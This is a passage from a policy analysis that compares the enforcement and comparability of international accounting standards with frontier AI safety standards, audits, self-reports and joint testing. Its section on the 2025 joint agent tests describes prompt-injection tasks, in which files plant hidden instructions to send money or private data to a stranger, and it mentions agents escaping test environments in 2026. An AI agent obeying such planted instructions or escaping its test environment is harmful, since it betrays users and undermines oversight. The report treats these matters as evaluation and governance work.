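| Five European countries that adopted IFRS and changed enforcement together | Up 18% to 23% |
| Other EU countries, on adopting IFRS | No reliable change |
| Countries outside the EU, on adopting IFRS | No reliable change |
| IFRS countries that changed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | Up about 16% after the change in enforcement |
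| Japan, which changed enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS | Up about 15% |

Investors in the average company in the five countries saved $350,000 to $1.5 million a year in trading costs, depending on how Christensen and colleagues measured those costs.

Strong institutions alone didn't make shares easier to trade. Australia's enforcement had long resembled Britain's, but Australia made no major change to it when adopting IFRS, and its companies' shares became no easier to trade. Companies that had chosen IFRS before it was compulsory gained only in the five countries that changed enforcement, and by about as much as companies switching for the first time. If investors had mainly valued being able to compare more companies under one standard, the early adopters should have gained in the other countries too.

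Christensen and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of IFRS from those of enforcement in the five countries, because both changed for the same companies at the same time. A clean test would randomly assign countries to change only their standards, only their enforcement, both or neither. The Japanese result shows that a country can gain from enforcement without IFRS. But Japan already had a full set of national standards, so its result is weak evidence about whether enforcement works without good standards.

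Other reforms, such as Germany's tightening of auditor regulation in 2005, may also have contributed to the gains. The researchers had to judge which changes were substantial, and they left out Denmark, whose reforms had been more gradual. They measured only one benefit and none of the costs. Their firmest conclusion is that the switch to IFRS was unlikely to be the main cause of the gains, or even an important one.

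### A challenge to the finding

Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, disagree. They repeated the 2013 analysis with its original method and got much the same results. They then changed the method, because economists have since found a flaw in designs that follow many groups switching at different times. Such designs partly compare companies that have just switched with companies that switched earlier. If the earlier group is still improving, the newer group's gain looks too small.

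Bonsall and colleagues avoided this by studying only a short period, from the second quarter of 2005 to the third quarter of 2006. They compared companies whose first IFRS accounts came in early 2006 with companies that had not yet switched. They also replaced the spread with a measure of trading costs based on price movements. The assumption is that when a share's price doesn't move all day, nobody had news valuable enough to cover the cost of trading, so a share with many such days is probably expensive to trade. This measure works better than the spread in emerging markets, where dealers' quoted prices are often unreliable.

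With this design, estimated trading costs fell in both groups of EU countries, by 41.2% in those that had changed enforcement and by 18.7% in those that had not. A combined measure like the one from 2013 improved by 18.2% and 10.7%, respectively. The shares that had been hardest to trade gained most. In countries without enforcement changes, trading costs fell by 29.4% for the shares that had been most expensive to trade and by a statistically insignificant 6.9% for the cheapest. Bonsall and colleagues expected this pattern because investors who know little about a company have the most to learn from better accounts.

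The shorter period avoids a problem in the earlier design, but it covers only the first three quarters after the switch, so it cannot show whether the gains lasted. It also doesn't fully rule out enforcement as their cause. Bonsall and colleagues controlled for events that affected every company in a country at the same time, but a regulator that begins to review IFRS accounts affects each company only when that company publishes them, which is also when IFRS takes effect. Every EU state had a legal duty to take appropriate measures to ensure compliance, and a modest effort in a country where researchers classed enforcement as unchanged would look the same as a gain from IFRS.

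Bonsall and colleagues accept this objection for countries with good regulators, where small improvements were likely. They rely instead on EU countries with weaker regulators and no recorded change in enforcement, where trading costs fell by 8.7%. This result is harder to dismiss, but it is also the smallest gain they found in the EU.

Neither team's main analysis found an average gain outside the EU. Bonsall and colleagues found that the least liquid shares there became harder to trade, although they did find gains there with an alternative method that they consider less rigorous. If the text of IFRS were enough to improve accounts, companies outside the EU should have benefited too. Together, the studies suggest that the common text probably helped a little in Europe, that companies gained considerably more where enforcement also improved, and that the text achieved little without much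 enforcement.

The results also suggest that public reviewers can do some of the enforcement that Ball wanted shareholders to do in court, since the reforms in the five countries were mostly new agencies, routine reviews, stronger penalties and bigger budgets. Ten years after Europe's switch, Ball still argued, in an article excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *IFRS*, that uniform practice was unlikely and would take more than creating regulators.

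The panel that reviewed German companies' accounts had no official powers and relied on companies to cooperate, although it could pass difficult cases to BaFin, the state financial regulator. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. Its auditors had approved its accounts for years, and the panel had not exposed the fraud. Germany then closed the panel and gave its work to BaFin. Routine reviews may make honest companies' accounts more reliable but still miss a company that forges its bank records.

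### How Europe coordinates its enforcers

The EU law that introduced IFRS required member states to take "appropriate measures" but did not define them, so some countries built new agencies while others changed little. Since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has tried to reduce these differences. It publishes common review priorities each year, issues guidelines on how to carry out reviews, and brings national enforcers together to discuss difficult cases. The national enforcers still examine the accounts and order the corrections.

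European enforcers usually impose mild sanctions. In 2025 Luxembourg's regulator examined the IFRS accounts of 24 of the 85 issuers it supervised and took action on 11, in each case by requiring a correction in future accounts, according to Paperjam's *Fix annual reports, Esma warns listed companies*. Enforcers choose which accounts to examine partly by risk, as ESMA (2026) explains in its annual report, so these figures don't show that nearly half of Luxembourg's companies had made mistakes.

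Enforcers across Europe check digital formatting much more widely. They examined the electronic filings of about 3,000 companies in 2025 and checked the data tags of 613 in more detail, according to XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA*. They took action on 13% of the detailed checks. A computer can find many of the errors in a filing's format, but a person has to read a bank's accounts to judge whether its estimate of credit losses was reasonable.

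Strong enforcement also doesn't guarantee good results. *Review of IFRS consequences in Europe* (O Cualain and Tawiah, 2022) compares research on Britain and Germany, which it classes as strong enforcers, with research on Spain and Italy, which it classes as weak ones. IFRS had larger effects in Britain and Germany, including bad ones such as higher audit fees. One study in the review covered 35 countries and found that earnings became less transparent after IFRS, particularly where enforcement was stronger. This may be because IFRS gave managers more room for judgement than some of the national standards it replaced. The review drew on only five or six papers for each of the four countries, so the comparison is not conclusive.

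### Who can enforce frontier AI requirements

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers over frontier AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe, or withdraw it.

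The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the same fines on a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office began with the mildest of these powers when it sent developers requests for information in August. A developer can receive such a request without being accused of a breach. The requests resemble the routine reviews that the five European countries introduced in 2005, since officials ask questions without waiting for a complaint.

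American states have much weaker sanctions. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators passed in June 2025. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

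California's law is already in force, but it gives officials little to enforce. The state has no right to test models, and the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably excludes most of the known incidents of 2026. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so the shareholder lawsuits that Ball considered essential in accounting have no close counterpart in California. Employees who report a danger have some legal protection against retaliation, and their reports may be how officials learn of broken promises.

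An enforcer needs access to the evidence, the expertise to understand it, and sanctions that companies take seriously. Few bodies that now deal with frontier AI have all three.

| Body | Access | Expertise | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator (accounting) | Published accounts, and company records in an investigation | Staff accountants | Corrections, fines and court cases |
| EU AI Office | Documents on demand, and models if it orders an evaluation | Own staff and outside experts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; can restrict or withdraw a model |
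| California attorney general | Published frameworks and the reports that developers file with the state | Lawyers | Up to $1 million a violation |
| New York attorney general, from 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Lawyers, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Specialist testers | None |
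| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Probably strong, through its members | Undecided |

The British institute's testers could tell whether a developer's bioweapons tests were too easy, but they can do nothing if the developer ignores them or stops sharing its models. A state attorney general can take the developer to court but would have to hire somebody to judge the tests. A government could give its own testers' findings legal consequences, although developers might then share less with them voluntarily.

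The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have ready access to expertise but no clear source of enforcement power. Its model, FINRA, can discipline brokerage firms because American law requires nearly all of them to join, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public. A developer that left the new authority could go on releasing models. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. The German panel's experience supports that view, since the panel also depended on the cooperation of the companies it reviewed, even though a state regulator backed it.

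### Outside auditors of AI developers

Outside evaluators test an AI developer's model, for instance by trying to make it help with a cyberattack. Outside auditors read the company's records and interview its staff to check whether it did what it promised. A developer with a lax safety framework could pass an audit even if its model was dangerous, and a developer that ignored its framework could still pass an evaluation by luck. In accounting, one firm usually does both jobs, checking the books and counting some of the stock in the warehouse.

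Developers still control most outside evaluations. They decide which evaluators to invite, how long the tests last, and often whether evaluators see the model before or after the developer adds safeguards. The EU code of practice, however, requires signers to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a developer could often use the second exception honestly.

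Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. The developers will pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in accounting. Nelson and colleagues found that accounting firms let many suspect figures stand. An AI auditor would probably find it harder to insist on a correction, because it would have no settled standard to cite and might depend on three or four developers for nearly all its income.

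Accounting regulators have reduced this problem but not removed it. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and barred the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Investors can also sue auditors who approve false accounts. AI auditors have no such inspector. The planned standards authority would certify them, but the auditors' main clients would run it.

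Access for auditors is also harder to arrange in AI than in accounting. A company's auditor needs bank statements and contracts, which are confidential but useless to most thieves. An AI auditor may need access to an unreleased model, details of its safeguards, or test results that describe how to make a weapon. Each person given this access adds a security risk. Developers therefore have a good reason to limit what outsiders see, and regulators will find it hard to tell when a developer is using it as an excuse.

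### Why a principle needs a stronger enforcer

A 72-hour deadline is easy to check. To enforce "test the model adequately", an enforcer has to know what the developer tested, understand what a better test would have found, and persuade a court that the difference matters. Enforcing a principle therefore takes more of all three things in the table above.

Sanctions also have to be larger. A company that cares only about money will comply if

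p × F > G

where p is the chance that an enforcer detects and proves a breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the requirement. Suppose that cutting a model's testing short saves a developer $10 million. Under a rule that requires 20 days of testing, an enforcer that can see the developer's logs might have a 90% chance of proving a breach, so a fine of just over $11 million would be enough. Under a principle that requires adequate testing, the developer would argue that its shorter tests were good enough, and the chance might fall to 20%. The fine would then have to exceed $50 million.

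A European fine could reach either amount for a large developer, while California's maximum for a single violation is below both. A court might find several violations, though, and developers also worry about their reputations and lawsuits under other laws. A penalty this small does more to enforce a requirement that a company can meet cheaply, such as filing a report on time, than one that could delay a product by months.

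The method of enforcement also matters. Before 2004, Britain's accounting review panel mostly waited for complaints. That can work for a rule, because a rival or journalist may notice a missed deadline. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a poor judgement made inside a developer's laboratory, so someone has to inspect. In the accounting experiments, principles restrained managers partly because the managers expected to be challenged, and a company that is never challenged can go ahead with whatever it had planned.

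Even a strong enforcer can do little with a bad rule. If the required tests missed a danger, the AI Office's experts could see it and still have no breach to act on. A principle lets a capable enforcer use its expertise, so the EU gains more from broad wording than a state with a few lawyers and a $1 million fine.

An international standard has to work in countries that differ in their ability to enforce it. A small country with no AI testers could check whether a developer reported a theft of model weights within 72 hours. If the standard only required "adequate" protection for the weights, the country would have to accept the developer's own judgment or rely on a foreign regulator that had inspected the developer's security.

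## Whether shared standards produced comparable practice

The enforcement studies measured how cheaply investors could trade a company's shares. That cost can fall because a regulator has started checking accounts, even if companies still report the same event differently. To learn whether IFRS made accounts more comparable, researchers had to compare the accounts themselves.

One way to measure comparability is to list the methods each company uses and count how many match, as Kvaal and Nobes did for 16 choices. But the researcher has to decide which choices to include and how much each one matters. A mismatch in methods may also make no difference to investors. For example, two shops that value their stock by different methods will report the same profit if prices and stock levels stay constant. De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*,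 therefore compared the figures that companies' accounting produces instead of the methods behind them.

### Putting the same events through two companies' accounts

De Franco and colleagues treat a company's accounting as a function that turns economic events into financial statements. Two companies are comparable if they would produce similar statements from the same events. Because companies never experience identical events, the method estimates each company's function from its past, then calculates what each would have reported in the other's circumstances.

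The events need a number. De Franco and colleagues use the return on the company's shares over a quarter, because investors mark the shares up when the company wins a large contract and down when it loses one. For the statements they use earnings, meaning the quarter's profit divided by the company's market value when the quarter began. They then fit a straight line to each company's previous 16 quarters:

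earnings = α + β × return

Here α is the profit the company typically reports in a quarter when its share price doesn't move, and β is how much of a change in its value appears in that quarter's profit. A company that immediately records the loss of a major customer will have a larger β than one that spreads that loss over five years.

Suppose company A's line is 1% + 0.05 × return, and the line for company B, in the same industry, is 1.2% + 0.10 × return. Over four years, A's shares rose by 10% in each of eight quarters and fell by 10% in each of the other eight. The table shows the result of applying both lines to A's returns.

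| A's share return | Earnings under A's accounting | Earnings under B's accounting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% (8 quarters) | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.7 points |
| Down 10% (8 quarters) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 points |

The average gap over the 16 quarters is 0.5 percentage points. De Franco and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means more comparable accounts:

comparability of A with B = −(1/16) × (sum of the 16 gaps)

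A's score with B is −0.5, where zero is a perfect score. If A was worth €1 billion at the start of a good quarter, it would report a profit of €15 million under its own accounting and €22 million under B's for the same events.

The result depends on which company's events go into the calculation. If B's shares rose and fell by 20% instead of 10%, putting B's returns through both lines would give an average gap of 1 point. Neither company's accounting would have changed, but larger events make the difference between the two easier to see.

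De Franco and colleagues tested the score on American companies by checking whether financial analysts found high-scoring companies easier to work with. In a sample of analysts' reports, an increase of one standard deviation in comparability raised the probability that an analyst would use one company as a benchmark for another by about 5%. An increase of the same size went with profit forecasts that were about 23% more accurate, and with 27% less disagreement between analysts. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful, though the cause could run the other way, since analysts may press the companies they follow to use similar accounting.

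The method has weaknesses that matter for the studies of IFRS. Share prices respond to profits expected many years ahead, which companies cannot record today under any accounting standard. A young software company and a mature one could apply identical accounting and have different lines, because the young company's share price depends mostly on profits expected far in the future. De Franco and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing companies only within an industry. The method also uses only earnings, so the score misses any difference that appears solely on the balance sheet.

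A high score also doesn't prove that the accounts are informative. If both companies reported a profit of exactly 1% of their value every quarter, whatever happened, every gap would be zero and the score would be perfect, but investors would learn nothing from the accounts. Under the FASB's definition, comparability should let users see differences between companies as well as similarities.

### What happened after companies switched to IFRS

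Early studies mostly found that comparability rose. Yip and Young (2012) examined companies in 17 European countries using three measures, including the similarity of companies' accounting functions, and concluded that compulsory IFRS had made accounts more comparable across borders. Barth and colleagues (2012) found that companies outside the United States became more comparable with American companies using US GAAP after moving to IFRS, although differences remained.

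*What Drives the Comparability Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption* (Cascino and Gassen, 2015) summarises both of those studies but reports a less encouraging result. Its main sample covers 9,848 listed companies in 29 countries from 2001 to 2008. Fourteen of the countries made IFRS compulsory and 15 did not, so the researchers could subtract changes common to both groups. They excluded companies that had chosen IFRS early, because those companies probably had different reasons for reporting well.

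Cascino and Gassen had to adapt the American method because companies in many countries do not publish quarterly accounts. They used annual figures and fitted one line to the four years before the switch to IFRS and another to the four years after it. A line fitted to four points is imprecise, so a real improvement is harder to detect. They repeated the analysis with half-yearly figures for 6,719 companies and reached the same main conclusions, but about two-thirds of that smaller sample came from the United States and Japan, which had not adopted IFRS.

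They also built a second version of the score that represents events with cash flow instead of share returns, because share prices may reflect news faster in some countries than in others. Without this check, that difference could be mistaken for a difference in accounts.

To make the scores easier to interpret, Cascino and Gassen ranked pairs of companies within each industry from 0% for the least comparable to 100% for the most. Pairs in the IFRS countries had an average rank of 50.6% before the switch. Adopting IFRS raised the average by 0.7 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

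Their figures for the years before IFRS help to explain why the gain was small. Countries with similar national standards had more comparable accounts than countries with very different ones, but pairs of countries in the top quarter for similarity ranked only 2.3 points higher for comparability than pairs in the bottom quarter. If the wording of standards explained so little of the difference between companies, replacing it could not have removed much of that difference.

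### Companies that complied, and companies that adopted a label

Cascino and Gassen suspected that many companies had not applied the new standards properly. They checked the 2006 accounts of 136 German and 153 Italian companies, all of which had been required to switch to IFRS, against a list of the standards' requirements. Companies in both countries mostly measured their assets and debts as required, but were much worse at making the required disclosures.

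German companies complied less than Italian ones with two measurement standards. They tended to expense development costs immediately when IFRS required them to record an asset, and to leave the market value of derivatives off the balance sheet. Both practices fit the cautious, cost-based accounting that German companies had used before IFRS. Kvaal and Nobes found that companies kept old practices where IFRS gave them a choice, but these German companies also kept some that IFRS did not allow.

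Italian companies whose auditor was one of the country's four leading firms scored about 24 percentage points higher on disclosure than other Italian companies. Companies from southern Italy disclosed less than northern ones. Companies with a government shareholder disclosed more in Germany and less in Italy. These are associations, and Cascino and Gassen warn that the auditors may not have caused the higher scores, since a company that wants to report well may choose a well-known firm.

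The researchers could not read the accounts of nearly 10,000 companies in the same detail, so they used three features that had predicted compliance (the type of auditor, the independence of the board and government ownership) to identify companies with strong reasons to comply. When both companies in a pair had strong reasons, IFRS raised their average percentile rank from 56.1 to 62.6. This gain was statistically significant, while the rest of the sample gained little or nothing.

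Countries with tighter enforcement also gained more, which agrees with the studies of share trading. This result is less secure because it appeared only when Cascino and Gassen stopped controlling for other fixed differences between countries, so the cause may be something else that those countries share.

The switch to IFRS also reduced comparability within countries. Most private companies kept using national standards, and Cascino and Gassen found that listed companies became less comparable with domestic private companies of similar size, industry and profitability. A local bank that lends to both would have found them harder to compare after 2005. An AI safety standard that applied only to the largest developers could create the same gap between them and smaller developers in the same country.

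In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) separated "serious" adopters, for whom IFRS was part of a wider effort to be transparent, from "label" adopters, who adopted IFRS in name but made few real changes. They classified companies in three ways, by changes in their incentives to report well, in their actual reporting, and in the scrutiny they faced.

When companies chose to adopt international standards, the average effect on investors was often zero, but results differed between serious and label adoptions. After serious adoptions, shares became easier to trade and the company's cost of capital fell, meaning that investors accepted a lower return for holding the shares. Neither happened after label adoptions, in which companies adopted the standards in name only. Daske and colleagues found a similar split when IFRS became compulsory.

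The study shows that investors could tell serious adopters from the others, even though both groups could say that they followed IFRS. It doesn't show that IFRS caused the serious adopters' gains. A company planning to raise money abroad might, in the same year, appoint a better-known auditor, lengthen its notes, add independent directors and adopt IFRS. If investors respond well, they may be responding only to the other changes.

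### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers used a comparison group. Yip and Young, like Cascino and Gassen, measured how much one company's results influence the share prices of others. If a carmaker reports a surprisingly good profit, investors also revise their view of carmakers that have yet to report, and should do so more confidently when the companies' accounts are comparable. Yip and Young found that this effect grew stronger in Europe after the switch. Cascino and Gassen repeated the test on 3,463 observations and found no increase distinguishable from chance.

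They suggest the difference arises because Yip and Young compared European companies before and after 2005, without including companies from countries that had kept their old standards. Suppose the effect became 10% stronger in Europe and 8% stronger everywhere else, perhaps because investors had begun to trade more internationally. The estimated effect of IFRS would be 10% in a study of Europe alone, but 2% in a study with a comparison group.

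The researchers also studied different questions. Barth and colleagues tested whether companies on IFRS had become more like American ones, while Yip and Young tested whether European companies had become more like each other. Both findings could therefore be right. The sample periods differ as well, and Cascino and Gassen's ends in 2008, when a financial crisis was changing how companies' profits responded to events.

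*The effects of mandatory IFRS adoption in the EU* (2015), a review by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, covers about 200 research papers. ICAEW concluded that comparability in the EU had on balance improved but was still incomplete, partly because IFRS allows choices and partly because companies and countries have different incentives. It could not tell how much of the improvement came from IFRS rather than from other reforms made at the same time. ICAEW also complained that researchers whose results contradict earlier ones often don't try to explain why, and suggested that policymakers fund studies that do.

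The accounts of listed companies in Europe probably became somewhat more comparable, and most of the gain was among companies that had their own reasons to apply the standards carefully.

### Convergence compared with adoption

American companies never adopted IFRS, so nobody can observe what adoption would have done for them. Germany offers a substitute because, before 2005, it let listed companies choose between German standards, US GAAP and international standards, and some chose US GAAP. Lin, Riccardi and Wang, in *Relative Effects of IFRS Adoption and IFRS Convergence on Financial Statement Comparability*, used those companies to compare how adoption and convergence affected comparability from 2002 to 2010.

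Lin and colleagues measured adoption by pairing the 47 German companies that had to move from US GAAP to IFRS in 2005 with similar German companies that had used international standards throughout. They measured convergence by pairing those long-standing IFRS users with American companies that stayed on US GAAP. Neither company in these pairs switched standards, so Lin and colleagues attribute any gain in comparability to the two boards' work on making their standards more alike.

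Both kinds of pair became more comparable, but adoption did not consistently produce a larger gain than convergence. This is surprising because adoption removes every difference between two texts at once, while convergence removes some of them slowly. Lin and colleagues estimated from companies' own reconciliations that switching from US GAAP to IFRS removed differences worth about 5% of net income and 3% of shareholders' equity, so adoption had room to improve comparability.

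The sample is small, and German companies that had volunteered for US GAAP were probably more interested in foreign investors than most. Germany also introduced its review panel in 2005, so the companies that switched had a new enforcer as well as new standards, although Lin and colleagues tried to control for this. The finding about convergence is weaker than the one about adoption, because the financial crisis hit German and American companies together in 2008 and could have made their profits respond to events in more similar ways even without the boards' work.

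None of these samples extends to 2018, when companies began applying the converged revenue standards, IFRS 15 and Topic 606. These standards are the best test of what convergence can do because their texts are nearly identical. But the comparability score is poorly suited to that test because it uses total profit, which also reflects the boards' different lease standards.

A cleaner test would be to give the same contracts to accountants working under each standard and compare the revenue they report. It could include customers whose chance of paying falls between the two boards' thresholds for "probable". The results would show how often the one deliberate difference in wording affects reported revenue, and how often accountants interpret identical wording differently.

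### What AI developers report about themselves

At the G7's request, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built a framework through which organisations voluntarily report how they carry out the Hiroshima code of conduct. These reports are the closest thing AI developers have to a common set of published accounts. The framework opened in February 2025 with the stated aim of making risk measures transparent and comparable.

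The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* draws on 20 of the first submissions. The OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including red-teaming. This finding is based on the organisations' own accounts, which the OECD publishes in full without checking.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read 24 first-round submissions and found them hard to compare. The form had 39 questions and no page limit, and submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one concentrated on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of systems built by others. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which the organisations could change later.

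Some of the trouble came from the wording of the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. A developer that asked two employees to attack its model over a weekend and one that hired 50 specialists for a month could both truthfully answer that they carry out red-teaming. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations rarely gave figures such as error rates, and that most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

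Companies have mixed feelings about a stricter format. Bogen and colleagues point out that when outsiders can't compare developers' practices, those with strong practices get little credit and those with weak ones benefit. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal to score the reports.

The OECD released a second version of the framework in late May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each one carries it out. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

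The new format already makes simple counts possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Russo and Choi (2026) found in *Governing agentic AI* that 20 of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they manage those risks over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

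These counts are weak evidence about the few companies that train the most capable models, because the respondents include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The counts also reflect only what organisations chose to mention. Some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without having written about it, and some of the eight may do so less thoroughly than their descriptions suggest, just as a company can claim to follow an accounting standard without applying it fully.

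### Scores for companies' safety frameworks

Outsiders have also scored the twelve safety frameworks that developers had published by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none came from MiniMax, Zhipu or 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the study for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

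Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40% but the ceiling would be 80%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
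| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, such as thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling to argue that companies could do better by copying one another. The ceiling is also a test of comparability, because every score would equal it if all twelve companies had made the same commitments. Some of the gap between the median and the ceiling exists because a few companies do more than the rest. But even Anthropic, which scored highest, was 20 points below the ceiling, entirely because other companies did better on some criteria. The companies therefore differed in which parts of good practice they adopted, as well as in how much they adopted.

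The gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of models to copy. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve were similarly vague about how much risk they would tolerate. Each scored below 25% on this measure, mainly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Stelling and colleagues note that their scores show whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and that another assessor might have scored some criteria differently. A company may also do more or less than it has written. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since changed their frameworks, and OpenAI has a new one for legal requirements, so the rankings may have changed.

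Like counting accounting policies, the exercise compares the texts meant to guide decisions. It cannot show what two companies would decide if they faced the same danger.

### Testing the same models in several countries

Governments have come closer to comparing results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises published by the international network of government AI institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, this time without the United States. The network had published no later exercise by November 2026.

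*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, which included participants from eight countries and the European Commission. Britain led the cybersecurity tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks, half on each subject. In one kind of task, a user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In another, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger.

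The organisers kept much of the fraud and leakage tests the same. They gave two models acting as agents, one large and one smaller, the same tasks and simulated tools. Some of the original tools used another AI model to generate their responses, which varied between runs, so the organisers rewrote these by hand to make sure every agent would see the same thing. Singapore ran the main tests and gave the other participants a guide to marking the answers. Two other models also acted as judges.

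Participants mainly varied the language, translating the tasks from English into eight others, including French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. Native speakers marked the results, so the markers changed along with the language. If an agent passed fewer tasks in Korean than in French, it might have behaved worse in Korean, or the Korean markers might have been stricter. The markers could also see the judge models' verdicts, which may have influenced them to agree and made the judge models look more accurate than they were.

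Seah and colleagues treat the exercise as a study of methods and play down the models' scores, since testers have little experience with agents. A small choice in scoring can change the results. When a harmless task contained a hidden instruction, the agent failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the task. Suppose an agent faces 100 such tasks. It obeys the hidden instruction in 30, ignores it and finishes the job in 50, and refuses the task in 20. Under the network's rule it passes 50% of the tasks, but a tester who counted only harmful actions as failures would report 70%.

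Testers can also differ in how they count technical faults. The network calculates its pass rate by dividing passes by all tasks, including those where a fault made the answer impossible to judge. If ten of 100 tasks broke down and the agent passed 50, its pass rate would be 50%, but a tester who left out the broken tasks would report 56%. The cybersecurity part of the exercise includes separate analyses of changes in prompt wording and of bugs in the simulated computers that the agents worked on.

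A safety threshold could fall between two such figures. If a standard required agents to pass 60% of these tasks, the agent in the first example would fail in a country that followed the network's rule and pass in one that counted only harmful actions, even though both had tested it on the same tasks. A standard with a numerical pass mark therefore also has to specify the scoring rules, and probably the software, the prompts and how to treat faults.

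The main fraud and leakage tests in the exercises also could not show whether nine institutes working separately would have reached the same results, because Singapore ran those tests centrally. France and South Korea did run variations of their own. Similarly, an accounting regulator would learn little about consistency between auditors if one firm audited every company and the others only translated and marked its work.

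### Whether two developers would act alike

De Franco and colleagues' question, applied to AI developers, would be whether the same evidence of danger leads two companies to the same decision about releasing, restricting or halting a model. No study has yet measured this. The OECD's counts and SaferAI's scores compare what companies write, and the joint tests compare how models behave.

Researchers could not apply the accounting method unchanged to AI developers. Share returns give accounting researchers a measure of events from outside the company, while most evidence about a model's dangers comes from the developer's own tests. The accounting studies also had thousands of companies and at least four years of results for each. Twelve developers with published frameworks form only 66 pairs to compare, and each developer makes only a few major release decisions a year.

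An experiment like the ones on leases would be more practical. Researchers could write ten files of invented test results, each describing what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and ask each developer's safety staff what the company would do under its framework. Suppose developer A would restrict the model in six cases and developer B in four, including three that A would also restrict. Both would release it in three others, so they would agree in six cases. Two developers that restricted models at those rates but chose the cases at random would agree in about five, so the shared commitments would have added almost no agreement.

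A company's answers about invented cases may not match what it does when delaying a release would cost it billions. Researchers could check the answers against real incidents, such as the escapes from test environments that developers disclosed in 2026, by comparing how quickly each company noticed, what it stopped and when it started again. But the incidents differed in seriousness, and the companies decided how much to disclose.

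High agreement would also need careful interpretation. Two developers that released every model, regardless of what was in the files, would agree in all ten cases, just as two companies that always reported the same profit would get a perfect comparability score. Researchers would need to include some cases in which nearly every independent expert would halt the model and some in which nearly every expert would release it, then check whether the developers could tell them apart.

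## How specific each frontier AI safety requirement should be

Even with data from nearly 10,000 companies, Cascino and Gassen found it hard to measure the effects of shared accounting standards. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI, and governments will probably write the first shared safety standards before anyone collects it. Until then, drafters can borrow from accounting, but only where the two fields are alike.

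### How far the comparison with accounting goes

In both accounting and frontier AI, rival jurisdictions want a common standard but also the final say over it. In both fields, companies employ most of the experts, and outsiders need to compare one company with another. Drafters of AI standards should therefore expect the carve-outs and local interpretations that accounting boards faced. Six differences between the fields affect how specific the wording should be.

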